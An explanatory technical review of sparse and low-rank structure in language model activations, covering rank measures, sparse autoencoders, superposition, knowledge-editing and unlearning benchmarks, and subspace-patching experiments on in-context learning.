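# Sparse and low-rank structure in language model activations, and its use for editing and removing knowledge

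## What do sparse and low-rank mean for a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. At every layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each piece of text, called an *activation*. It may be possible to describe activations with fewer numbers than they contain. A set of activations is *low-rank* if every member is a weighted sum of the same few directions. A single activation is *sparse* if it can be described by a list, such as one value per neuron or per learned concept, in which only a few entries are nonzero.

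Both properties interest people who want to change what a model knows. *Knowledge editing* changes a model's answer about one chosen fact while keeping its other behaviour the same. *Unlearning* removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. If a fact occupies only a small part of the activations, changing only that part might leave everything else undisturbed. How small that part is depends on what one counts.

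### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". The model cuts the prompt into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to what was already there:

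x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of attention and m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model used in many of the experiments, this stream has 4,096 entries per token.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. At "by", it adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones. The MLP works on one token at a time. It maps the residual vector to a longer one (14,336 entries in Llama 3.1 8B) and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting entries are the *MLP neurons*. A *down-projection* matrix then maps them back to a vector of the original length. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

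Geva and colleagues studied how "Apple" gets there by blocking parts of this computation in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In their account, early MLPs first add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's vector at layer 22 pointed towards "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%.

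Newer work complicates this picture. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for minimal sets of layers that must process the subject before the answer becomes available. The sets usually contained several layers, often not adjacent, and most facts had at least one backup set. Where recall happens also varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), it happens mainly in early MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B and in early attention layers in most Qwen models.

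An experimenter can read activations at several points in a layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the attention output, the MLP activations (the neurons, before the down-projection), the MLP output (after the down-projection) and the residual stream.

### Directions, subspaces and rank

Suppose activations had three entries instead of 4,096. A *direction* is a vector of length one, such as u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. A *subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. For example, u and (0, 0, 1) span a plane. *Orthogonal projection* replaces an activation with the nearest point in the subspace. The projection of (4, 2, 1) onto this plane is (3, 3, 1), and the remainder, (1, −1, 0), is perpendicular to the plane. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace, the projection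 of h is UUᵀh. Subtracting this projection from h removes the activation's component in the subspace. Much of the work on editing and removing knowledge refines these two operations, projection and subtraction.

The four activations (3, 3, 1), (3, 3, −1), (−3, −3, 1) and (−3, −3, −1) all lie in the plane, so their *rank*, the number of independent directions among them, is 2. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and orders them from largest *singular value* to smallest. A direction's singular value is the square root of the summed squares of the activations' coordinates along it. The first direction is u, with singular value √72, or about 8.5. The second is (0, 0, 1), with singular value 2, and the third has singular value 0. Because the four activations average to zero, these directions are also their *principal components*, and each one's share of the variance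 is its squared singular value divided by the total. The first accounts for 72/76, or 95%, and the second for 4/76, or 5%. If the average isn't zero, one subtracts it first, because otherwise the top direction may mostly point toward the average.

The number of dimensions these activations use depends on the measure, so two papers can report very different dimensions for the same data. The exact rank here is 2. Counting the components needed to reach 90% of the variance gives 1. The *effective rank*, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one, gives 1.6. Real activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, so their exact rank is usually as high as it can be, and published figures are nearly always threshold counts or effective ranks. For example, Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware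 Key-Value Mappings*, collect activations for 10,000 subjects and keep the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values reach a chosen share of the total.

The sample size also limits the measured rank. Fifty activations cannot have a rank above 50, so a small sample looks low-rank in 4,096 dimensions whatever the model does. Variance also doesn't measure importance, since a direction with 5% of the variance could be the one that determines the model's answer.

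### Sparsity depends on the basis

*Structured Compressed Sensing* (Duarte and Eldar, 2011), a signal processing review, defines a vector as K-sparse "in the basis or frame" Ψ if K columns of Ψ are enough to build it. Sparsity therefore depends on the choice of basis. The vector (3, 3, 0) has two nonzero entries as written, but only one if the first axis points along (1, 1, 0). Rank doesn't depend on the basis, because any invertible change of coordinates preserves it, although only rotations preserve the singular values and therefore the variance shares. Neither property implies the other. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are as sparse as nonzero vectors can be, but together they have rank 3. The multiples of (1, 1, 1) have rank 1, but none except zero is sparse.

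In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that a model would behave identically if one transformed the vectors in a representation such as the residual stream and undid the transformation in the weights that read them. Individual entries of the residual stream therefore have no special status, whereas MLP neurons do, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues say that the neurons form a *privileged basis*.

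The effect on measurements is large. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that preserves subject–verb agreement when average values replace all the other units. They needed about 100 times fewer units among the MLP activations than among the MLP outputs, though a single matrix multiplication separates the two. (Whether each of those neurons has an understandable meaning is a separate dispute.)

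Another option is to learn a basis. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinearity, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in the classic version, a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. *Position* (2025) explains that the list can be longer than the activation as long as few entries are nonzero at once, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses by making the list short. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate direction for one concept, or *feature*. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an SAE describes an activation only up to an error term.

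Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also assume one direction per feature, which is sometimes wrong. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the months of the year form a ring in Mistral-7B, which takes two directions to represent. If a feature needs d directions but an SAE can use only k at a time for it, with k < d, the number of directions the SAE must learn grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. For a ring and one direction at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this lower bound. A count of active SAE features can therefore overstate how many concepts are present. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and concludes that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge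 how well SAEs work.

### Activations are not weights

Sparse and low-rank also describe a model's *weights*, the fixed numbers that training produces, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A sparse weight matrix has mostly zero entries, but it can still produce dense activations. The identity matrix, for example, is extremely sparse and leaves a dense activation unchanged. A matrix with no zeros can also lead to sparse activations if it feeds a nonlinearity that switches most neurons off.

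The same goes for rank. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, an editing method that treats the down-projection matrix W as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token form a *key* k, and the matrix returns a *value* v = Wk. To store a new value v* for the key k*, ROME sets

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises how keys vary over ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the old. The added matrix has rank one. For any other key k, the output moves along Λ by an amount proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. Every change therefore points in one direction, but it reaches every key for which that product is not zero. None of this requires the activations to be low-rank, and the keys could fill the whole space.

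Low-rank activations also produce low-rank weight updates, because a gradient step on a weight matrix is a sum of outer products, each of an output error and an input activation. If the inputs have rank r, the update has rank at most r.

### Features as directions, and superposition

The usual explanation for structure in activations is the *linear representation hypothesis*: a model represents each feature of its input as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), attention carries a "Michael" feature to the token "Jordan", an MLP combines the two and adds a "basketball" feature, and attention carries that feature to the end of the prompt.

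The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples: days of the week lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for some features is almost impossible to refute, because one can always say that a failed case was not one of them. The survey proposes testing the hypothesis only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. It also separates two questions that papers often merge: whether a linear function can read the feature from the activation, and whether the model uses that representation to produce its output.

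The accuracy of a linear classifier can depend heavily on the choice of feature. In a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that labeled pieces as "black" or "white" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those that labeled them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

The counterexamples are a smaller problem for subspace methods than for single-direction methods. A circle fits in a plane, which has only two dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

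Language involves far more concepts than a residual stream has entries, so the features can't all have perpendicular directions. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which lets it store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

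Superposition makes features interfere with each other. When feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up 31% of its neighbour's value. This is tolerable only if the neighbour is rarely active, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice. If a linear function must recover every feature, the number rises to roughly k² times a logarithm of m. The linear case is probably the relevant one, since each part of a transformer starts with a linear map. In both cases, the number of storable features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that only a few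 are active at once.

### How sparse features make low-rank tasks

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write an activation as f(x) = Az(x). The columns of A are the feature directions, which far outnumber the activation's dimensions, and z(x) lists the feature values for the input x, nearly all of which are zero.

If the prompts for a task use only k features in total, every activation is a linear combination of the same k columns of A, so the task's activations have rank at most k. When activations from many tasks are pooled, each new feature may raise the rank by one, up to the dimension of the activation space.

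For example, six feature directions in four dimensions could be a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), a₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), a₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a₆ = (1, 2, 3, 4), not scaled to length one so that the numbers stay simple. Any four of them are linearly independent, which is called being in *general position*.

| Data | Features in use | Example activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
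| Task A | a₁, a₂ | (2, 5, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Task B | a₃, a₄ | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 2 |
| Task C | a₅, a₆ | (3, 5, 7, 9) | 2 |
| All three pooled | all six | any of the above | 4 |

Principal component analysis of the pooled activations would show that they use all four dimensions and would reveal no structure, even though every activation lies in one of three planes. Such a set is called a *union of subspaces*. It is not a subspace, because the sum of an activation from task A and one from task B uses four features and belongs to neither task. *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms* (2011) gives the number of possible subspaces as n-choose-k when k of n features are active at a time. That makes 15 possible planes here and vastly more subspaces in a real model. High rank over all text is therefore not evidence against low rank within a task.

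In this argument, k is the total number of distinct features used across all of a task's prompts. A prompt that asks for the capital of France may involve few features, but a hundred such prompts about different countries involve a hundred countries. Prompts also carry features for their language, grammar and topic. A task's activations can therefore be sparse on every prompt and still have a high rank across the whole set.

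Separate subspaces are not necessarily perpendicular. Tasks A and C share no feature, and their planes meet only at zero, but deleting task C's plane from a₁ still removes 70% of a₁'s squared length. In thousands of dimensions, the overlap between a given pair of directions is typically much smaller. But a model with more features than dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular, so deleting one subspace will generally remove some of the activation in others.

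Peng and colleagues tested whether real activations behave as if they had a fixed set of underlying features. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in each of five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59% of features matched. The match rate for principal components was mostly zero and never above 15%, so they seem to reflect the chosen data at least as much as the model. This evidence comes from embedding models, so applying it to the inner layers of a text-generating model is still an inference.

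### Editing, unlearning and their benchmarks

Editing papers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, (s, r, o), and an edit as a change to (s, r, o*). In an example from Park and colleagues, the subject is Chrome, the relation is "was developed by", and the edit changes the object from Google to Apple. Three scores are standard. *Efficacy* measures whether the edit works on its own prompt, *generalization* whether it works on paraphrases of that prompt, and *specificity* whether related facts that were not meant to change stay the same.

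CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. Its efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. Its specificity score is how often the old object remains more probable for neighbouring subjects that share it. A combined score takes the harmonic mean of efficacy, specificity and a third score for paraphrased prompts, so one bad result lowers it sharply. On GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning and ROME both scored 100% on efficacy, but fine-tuning scored 40% on specificity and ROME scored 75%, compared with 78% for the unedited model.

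ZsRE, an older question set, pairs each fact with a paraphrase and an unrelated fact, and measures plain accuracy. Its specificity score is not very sensitive to damage. In the same experiments, it stayed between 23 and 25% for every method, including some that did visible damage on CounterFact.

Papers can use the same metric name for different tests. Park and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as effective only if the model generates the new object, and they use only facts that the model got right before the edit. An edit that makes "Apple" more likely than "Google" but leaves a third word most likely passes Meng and colleagues' test and fails Park and colleagues' test. Unedited models score 100% on specificity in Park and colleagues' version, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

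Unlearning experiments use a *forget set*, the data whose content the model should forget, and a *retain set*, the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. The most common test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 4,157 questions, while later papers use one with 3,668. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so that the benchmark is safe to publish.

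A successful method lowers accuracy on WMDP, ideally to the 25% expected from guessing, without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. A model with a low WMDP score may still contain the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it. To check, researchers use a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on part of the forgotten material and measure whether the rest comes back.

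## Are a model's activations low-rank across all text?

The broadest test of low-rank structure is to pool activations from millions of tokens of ordinary text and examine their singular values. Attention outputs use noticeably fewer dimensions than they have, while MLP outputs and the residual stream usually use most of theirs. However, the same spectrum can count as low-rank by one measure and nearly full-rank by another.

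### Three measures of rank

Take a matrix whose rows are activations, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Papers often call the square of a singular value the *energy* of its direction. Two of the three common measures, the effective rank and the threshold count, are familiar from the previous section, and the stable rank is new:

- The *effective rank* is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it is n.
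- The *stable rank* is the total energy divided by the energy of the first direction, or (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁².
- The *energy threshold* is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy, often 90%.

Suppose there are ten singular values, one equal to 10 and nine equal to 1. They sum to 19, so the shares are 10/19 for the first and 1/19 for each of the others. The entropy is 1.73 and the effective rank is about 5.7. The total energy is 100 + 9 = 109, so the stable rank is 1.09. The first direction holds 92% of the energy, so a 90% threshold gives a rank of 1. A 95% threshold gives 5, and a 99% threshold gives 9.

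The measures disagree mainly because two of them square the singular values. The largest singular value is 53% of the sum of the singular values but 92% of the sum of their squares. Papers also differ in what they call "effective rank". Some use the term for a threshold count, and others compute the entropy from squared singular values, which gives an effective rank of 1.6 here.

### What pooled measurements found

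Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the most careful pooled measurement in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million vectors each from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, running on a large English collection of web text, code and scientific papers. After subtracting the mean and discarding vectors of extreme length, they found an effective rank of about 60% of the 4,096 dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. Five repetitions of the attention measurement on different samples gave a mean effective rank of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so sampling error is negligible.

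They also tested how many directions the model needs. They projected the activations onto their top singular directions and measured how much this recovered of the predictive performance lost when the activations are set to zero. Recovering 99% took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95% for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Even weak directions of the residual stream therefore matter for predicting ordinary text.

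Wang and colleagues trace the lower rank of attention outputs largely to the matrix that maps the attention heads' results back into the residual stream. Each head can write only to a limited subspace. Together these subspaces could fill all 4,096 dimensions, but they overlap, and the matrix shrinks some directions much more than others.

The 90% figure for the residual stream doesn't hold for every model and type of text. It was similar in GPT-2 and two Pythia models (85 to 91%), but in Qwen3-8B the effective rank was 3,140 of 4,096 (77%) on Chinese text and 2,000 (49%) on code. In Qwen3-4B it was 990 of 2,560 (39%) on general English text. The residual stream usually has a higher effective rank than the attention outputs, but it had a lower one in Qwen3-8B on code and in Qwen3-4B on English text.

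Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about MLPs. As groundwork for GEDIT, an editing method, they collected about 40 million MLP neuron activation vectors from Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. The top 1% of singular values made up over 23% of the total, which they describe as a "latent low-rank structure".

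The two groups measured different vectors, one after the down-projection and the other before it, but this isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also list how many directions each energy threshold requires:

| Share of energy | Llama 3 8B (14,336 neurons) | GPT-J (16,384 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 1 |
| 30% | 375 | 9 |
| 50% | 1,472 | 639 |
| 90% | 9,104 | 9,773 |
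| 95% | 11,314 | 12,453 |

In Llama, the top 1% of directions is 143 directions, so the 23% figure fits this table if it refers to squared singular values. If we treat the singular values as constant between the listed thresholds, the effective rank is roughly 12,600, or 88% of the dimensions, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found for MLP outputs. In GPT-J, one direction holds at least 10% of the energy, so the stable rank is at most 10, but the same rough calculation gives an effective rank near 14,300.

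Both descriptions are correct, because a few directions carry a disproportionate share of the energy and thousands of weak ones carry most of the rest. "Low-rank" is misleading if it suggests that those few directions are enough, since keeping only the top 1% of directions in Llama would discard more than three quarters of the energy.

Widening an MLP seems to add mostly weak directions. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small Llama-style models (70 to 250 million parameters) with MLPs of eight widths. They computed an entropy-based rank from the squared singular values, and also the *participation ratio*, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, which depends mostly on the strongest directions. By their fitted curves, doubling the width multiplied the entropy-based rank by 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, though the trend in the participation ratio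 was noisy.

### Means, outliers and small samples

Three features of the data can make activations look low-rank when most of their variation is not.

A large mean can make activations look low-rank if it isn't subtracted. If the singular value of 10 in the worked example comes entirely from the mean, subtracting the mean leaves nine equal singular values, and the effective rank, the stable rank and the 90% threshold are all 9.

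Real models can have means this large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the average activation for each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. At GPT-2's last layer, the overall mean of these averages had a length of 379, and a typical average was about 0.3 times that length away from it. If all the distances were equal, the mean would account for 92% of the energy, as in the worked example. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the mean of the inputs to a late MLP in Qwen3-0.6B was almost parallel to the first singular direction, with a cosine near 0.99.

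A few enormous vectors have a similar effect. In many models, the first token of a text acquires an activation hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's activation, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely the others align with it. Since the total energy is M + R, the stable rank is at most 1 + R/M. If the first of 1,000 tokens has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the stable rank is at most 1.001, even if the other 999 activations point in completely different directions.

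Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the causal claim by stopping the first MLP of Llama 3 8B from adding to the first token's vector. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers, where it normally falls to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the amplified vector is nearly the same for every input, so pooling more texts wouldn't remove the problem. Researchers have to exclude such vectors, as Wang and colleagues did, or report results with and without them.

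Finally, a small sample can make activations look lower-rank than they are, even if it has as many activations as dimensions. For random vectors that vary equally in all directions, a sample as large as the dimension gives an effective rank of about 80% of the true value. A sample ten times that size gives about 99%. Tokens from the same document also tend to have similar activations, so a sample from a few documents contains less independent information than its size suggests.

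Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that effective rank, as a share of the dimension, falls as models grow. Some of that decline could come from how they measured it. They computed effective rank separately for each batch of text and averaged the results, and the effective rank of a batch can't exceed its number of tokens. With 2,000 tokens per batch, for instance, the highest possible share would be 29% for the 6,912 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 1B and 9% for the 21,504 in a layer of Gemma 3 27B.

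### How many neurons does each token need?

The main subject of that study was sparsity, which concerns individual activations and so doesn't depend on pooling. In older networks, many neurons output exactly zero. Most current models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which small values count as zero.

Szatkowski and colleagues based the decision on performance. For each activation, they kept the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in every layer at once and lowered the fraction until average accuracy on nine tasks fell below 99% of its original level. The highest share of zeros before that point is the *critical sparsity*. For the MLP neurons, it was:

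| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. The vectors that enter the MLP tolerate fewer zeros than the neurons do (37% in Llama 3.1 8B), which fits the earlier point that neurons, unlike the residual stream, form a privileged basis.

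This sparsity is moderate. At 52% sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B still uses about 6,900 neurons per layer for each token. Because the method applies one simple rule to all layers, a better rule could probably remove more neurons. Sparsity on each token also does not imply low rank across tokens.

Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. An average over general text therefore doesn't show how many neurons a particular task needs.

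### Attention within a single context

Attention looks much lower-rank within a single passage. Each attention head computes a *query* and a *key* for every token, which are vectors of 64 or 128 entries in the models discussed here. The inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second.

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) computes the inner products between queries and keys for 256-token passages from five books, using five models with up to 7 billion parameters. With each row's mean subtracted, the typical head needed 2 to 11 components to reach 90% of the variance, while the product of the weight matrices that generate queries and keys needed 38 to 75. Lee concludes that the low rank comes from the text, that the relevant subspace changes with every context, and that no fixed projection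 can capture it.

The experiment supports the first of these claims better than the other two. A flat weight spectrum shows that a head *could* respond to many directions, but not that different texts use different ones. Lee found that the number of components varied by at most one across the five books, but didn't compare the directions themselves. The counts would be just as similar if every book used the same ten directions.

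A training experiment in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly. It compressed keys and values into small subspaces so that computers with slow connections could train a model together. With a fixed subspace, an 800-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 26.57 on web text (lower is better). When the model could rotate the subspace for each chunk of text, perplexity fell to 22.64. Random rotations gave 24.93, so part of the improvement didn't depend on fitting the subspace to the text. The models were trained with this compression, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

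Ramasinghe and colleagues also report that queries and keys in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have a stable rank of only about 0.1% of the maximum. Their definition doesn't subtract the mean, so a single large shared direction could account for much of this low rank.

### From pooled text to a single task

A high rank across pooled text doesn't rule out small subspaces for individual tasks, as the union-of-subspaces example showed. The number of dimensions also depends on the kind of text. In Qwen3-8B, it falls from 3,140 for Chinese text to 2,000 for code, though code is still far broader than one task.

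A low pooled rank also doesn't guarantee that the subspace captures every task in the pool. It would if all activations lay exactly in the subspace, but a threshold only guarantees that the subspace holds most of the energy. If a task supplies one token in every thousand, with activations of typical length, it contributes about 0.1% of the energy, so a subspace that holds 99% of the total could miss the task completely. The same applies to a rare fact.

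Activations pooled across general text provide a baseline for judging whether a task's activations are low-rank. Any small sample looks low-rank, so a task counts as low-rank only if its activations have a clearly lower rank than an equally large sample from general text. The comparison has to use the same measure and treat means and outliers the same way for both samples.

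## Does a single task or fact occupy a small subspace?

There is fairly good evidence that a task occupies a small subspace. In two models, a few dozen dimensions near the last layer carry most of what the examples in a prompt contribute to the answer. The evidence for facts is more mixed. A simple linear map reproduces a model's answers for about half of the relations in the main study, but fails on others that the model answers correctly. In both cases, finding a small subspace is easier than showing that the model uses it.

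### Three ways to find a subspace

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA) of activations from task prompts. The directions along which these activations vary most may have little to do with the task. Suppose that activations vary along just two perpendicular directions, one that all text shares and one that matters for the task:

| Direction | Variance in task text | Variance in other text | Share of task variance | Ratio of variances |
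|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100 | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Task | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 |

PCA ranks the shared direction first, and a researcher who keeps 99% of the variance would throw the task direction away. Comparing the two kinds of text reverses the order. If C_task and C_other are the covariance matrices, this second method looks for the direction u that maximises

uᵀC_task u / uᵀC_other u

The solutions satisfy C_task u = λC_other u, where λ is the ratio. In the example, the task direction wins by 100 to 1.

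The ratio can also be high for a direction that the activations barely use. A direction with variance 0.001 in task text and 0.000001 elsewhere scores 1,000. Adding a small constant to the denominator fixes this. With 0.01 added, that direction scores 0.1 and the task direction still scores 50. The ratio also misses a vector that every task prompt adds equally to the activation, because that vector has no variance within the task. Only the difference between the two means would reveal it. The comparison text matters as well, because if the task is in English and the other text is in French, the top direction may simply separate the languages.

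Both methods find correlations. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), looks for a subspace that changes the model's output. The experimenter runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, which give activations h_b and h_s, and replaces the base activation with

h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b)

This patch copies the source's component in the subspace and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that DAS trains U so that the patched output follows a simple causal model of the task. For instance, copying the "country" part of an activation from a prompt about Rome into one about Paris should change the answer from France to Italy. The share of patches that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. DAS can find a direction with very little variance if the output depends on it, but searching for a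 large effect creates other problems.

### The concept-subspace experiment

The most direct test concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", it should continue with "Rome". In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 34 relations from CounterFact, such as country to capital, with 90 held-out questions for each. Clean prompts contained twelve examples. Corrupted versions had the same format and length but no consistent pattern, for example because the answers were in the wrong order.

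They first copied the whole residual-stream vector at the final token from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, this had almost no effect in the first 15 layers and a strong effect only after layer 21. They chose layer 30 of 32.

To find the subspace, they put the layer-30 activations in the rows of a matrix H. The rows of a second matrix Y held the output vectors of the correct answers, meaning the vectors that the model compares with its final activation to score each token. The singular value decomposition of HᵀY/n, where n is the number of prompts, then ranks directions in activation space by how closely they track the answer, instead of by variance alone. Keeping 98% of the squared singular values took 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. Patching gave these results:

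| What the patch replaces | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything except that subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Full activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Nothing (clean prompt) | 0 | 66.0% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues then tried to redirect the model, using entities that have two relations, by copying activations from a prompt about one relation into a prompt about the other. Copying the concept subspace switched the answer to the other relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. Replacing the full activation succeeded in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other.

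Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where patching 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the gap, while patching the remaining dimensions lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. The effect was weaker on a translation task in which Llama had to infer from the examples whether to answer in French or Spanish. A 92-dimensional subspace restored 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the full activation.

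These results show that the useful information at layer 30 fits in a small subspace, but they don't show that this information is the task. The method selects directions that track the answer, at a layer where the model has almost finished computing it, and the clean and corrupted prompts ask the same question. The patch may therefore transfer the answer "Rome" instead of the rule "name the capital". Swapping relations doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the injected activation probably also contains the other relation's answer. A better test would patch from a prompt with the same relation but a different question. If the subspace carried the rule, the model would still answer the question in its own prompt.

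Tang and colleagues have some evidence that the subspace represents relations. They scored how well the activation changes caused by examples cluster by relation and by prompt format, on a scale from −1 to 1. Inside the subspace, the changes clustered by relation (0.41) but not by format (−0.01). Outside it, they clustered slightly by format (0.17) and hardly at all by relation (0.02). But the answers for one relation tend to resemble each other (they may all be cities, or all languages), so a subspace that represents answers could produce the same clusters.

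The 73 dimensions also cover 34 relations together, so they are not an estimate for a single task. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the number depends on the estimation method and the 98% threshold. Their formula for HᵀY/n doesn't subtract the means, which may lower the count.

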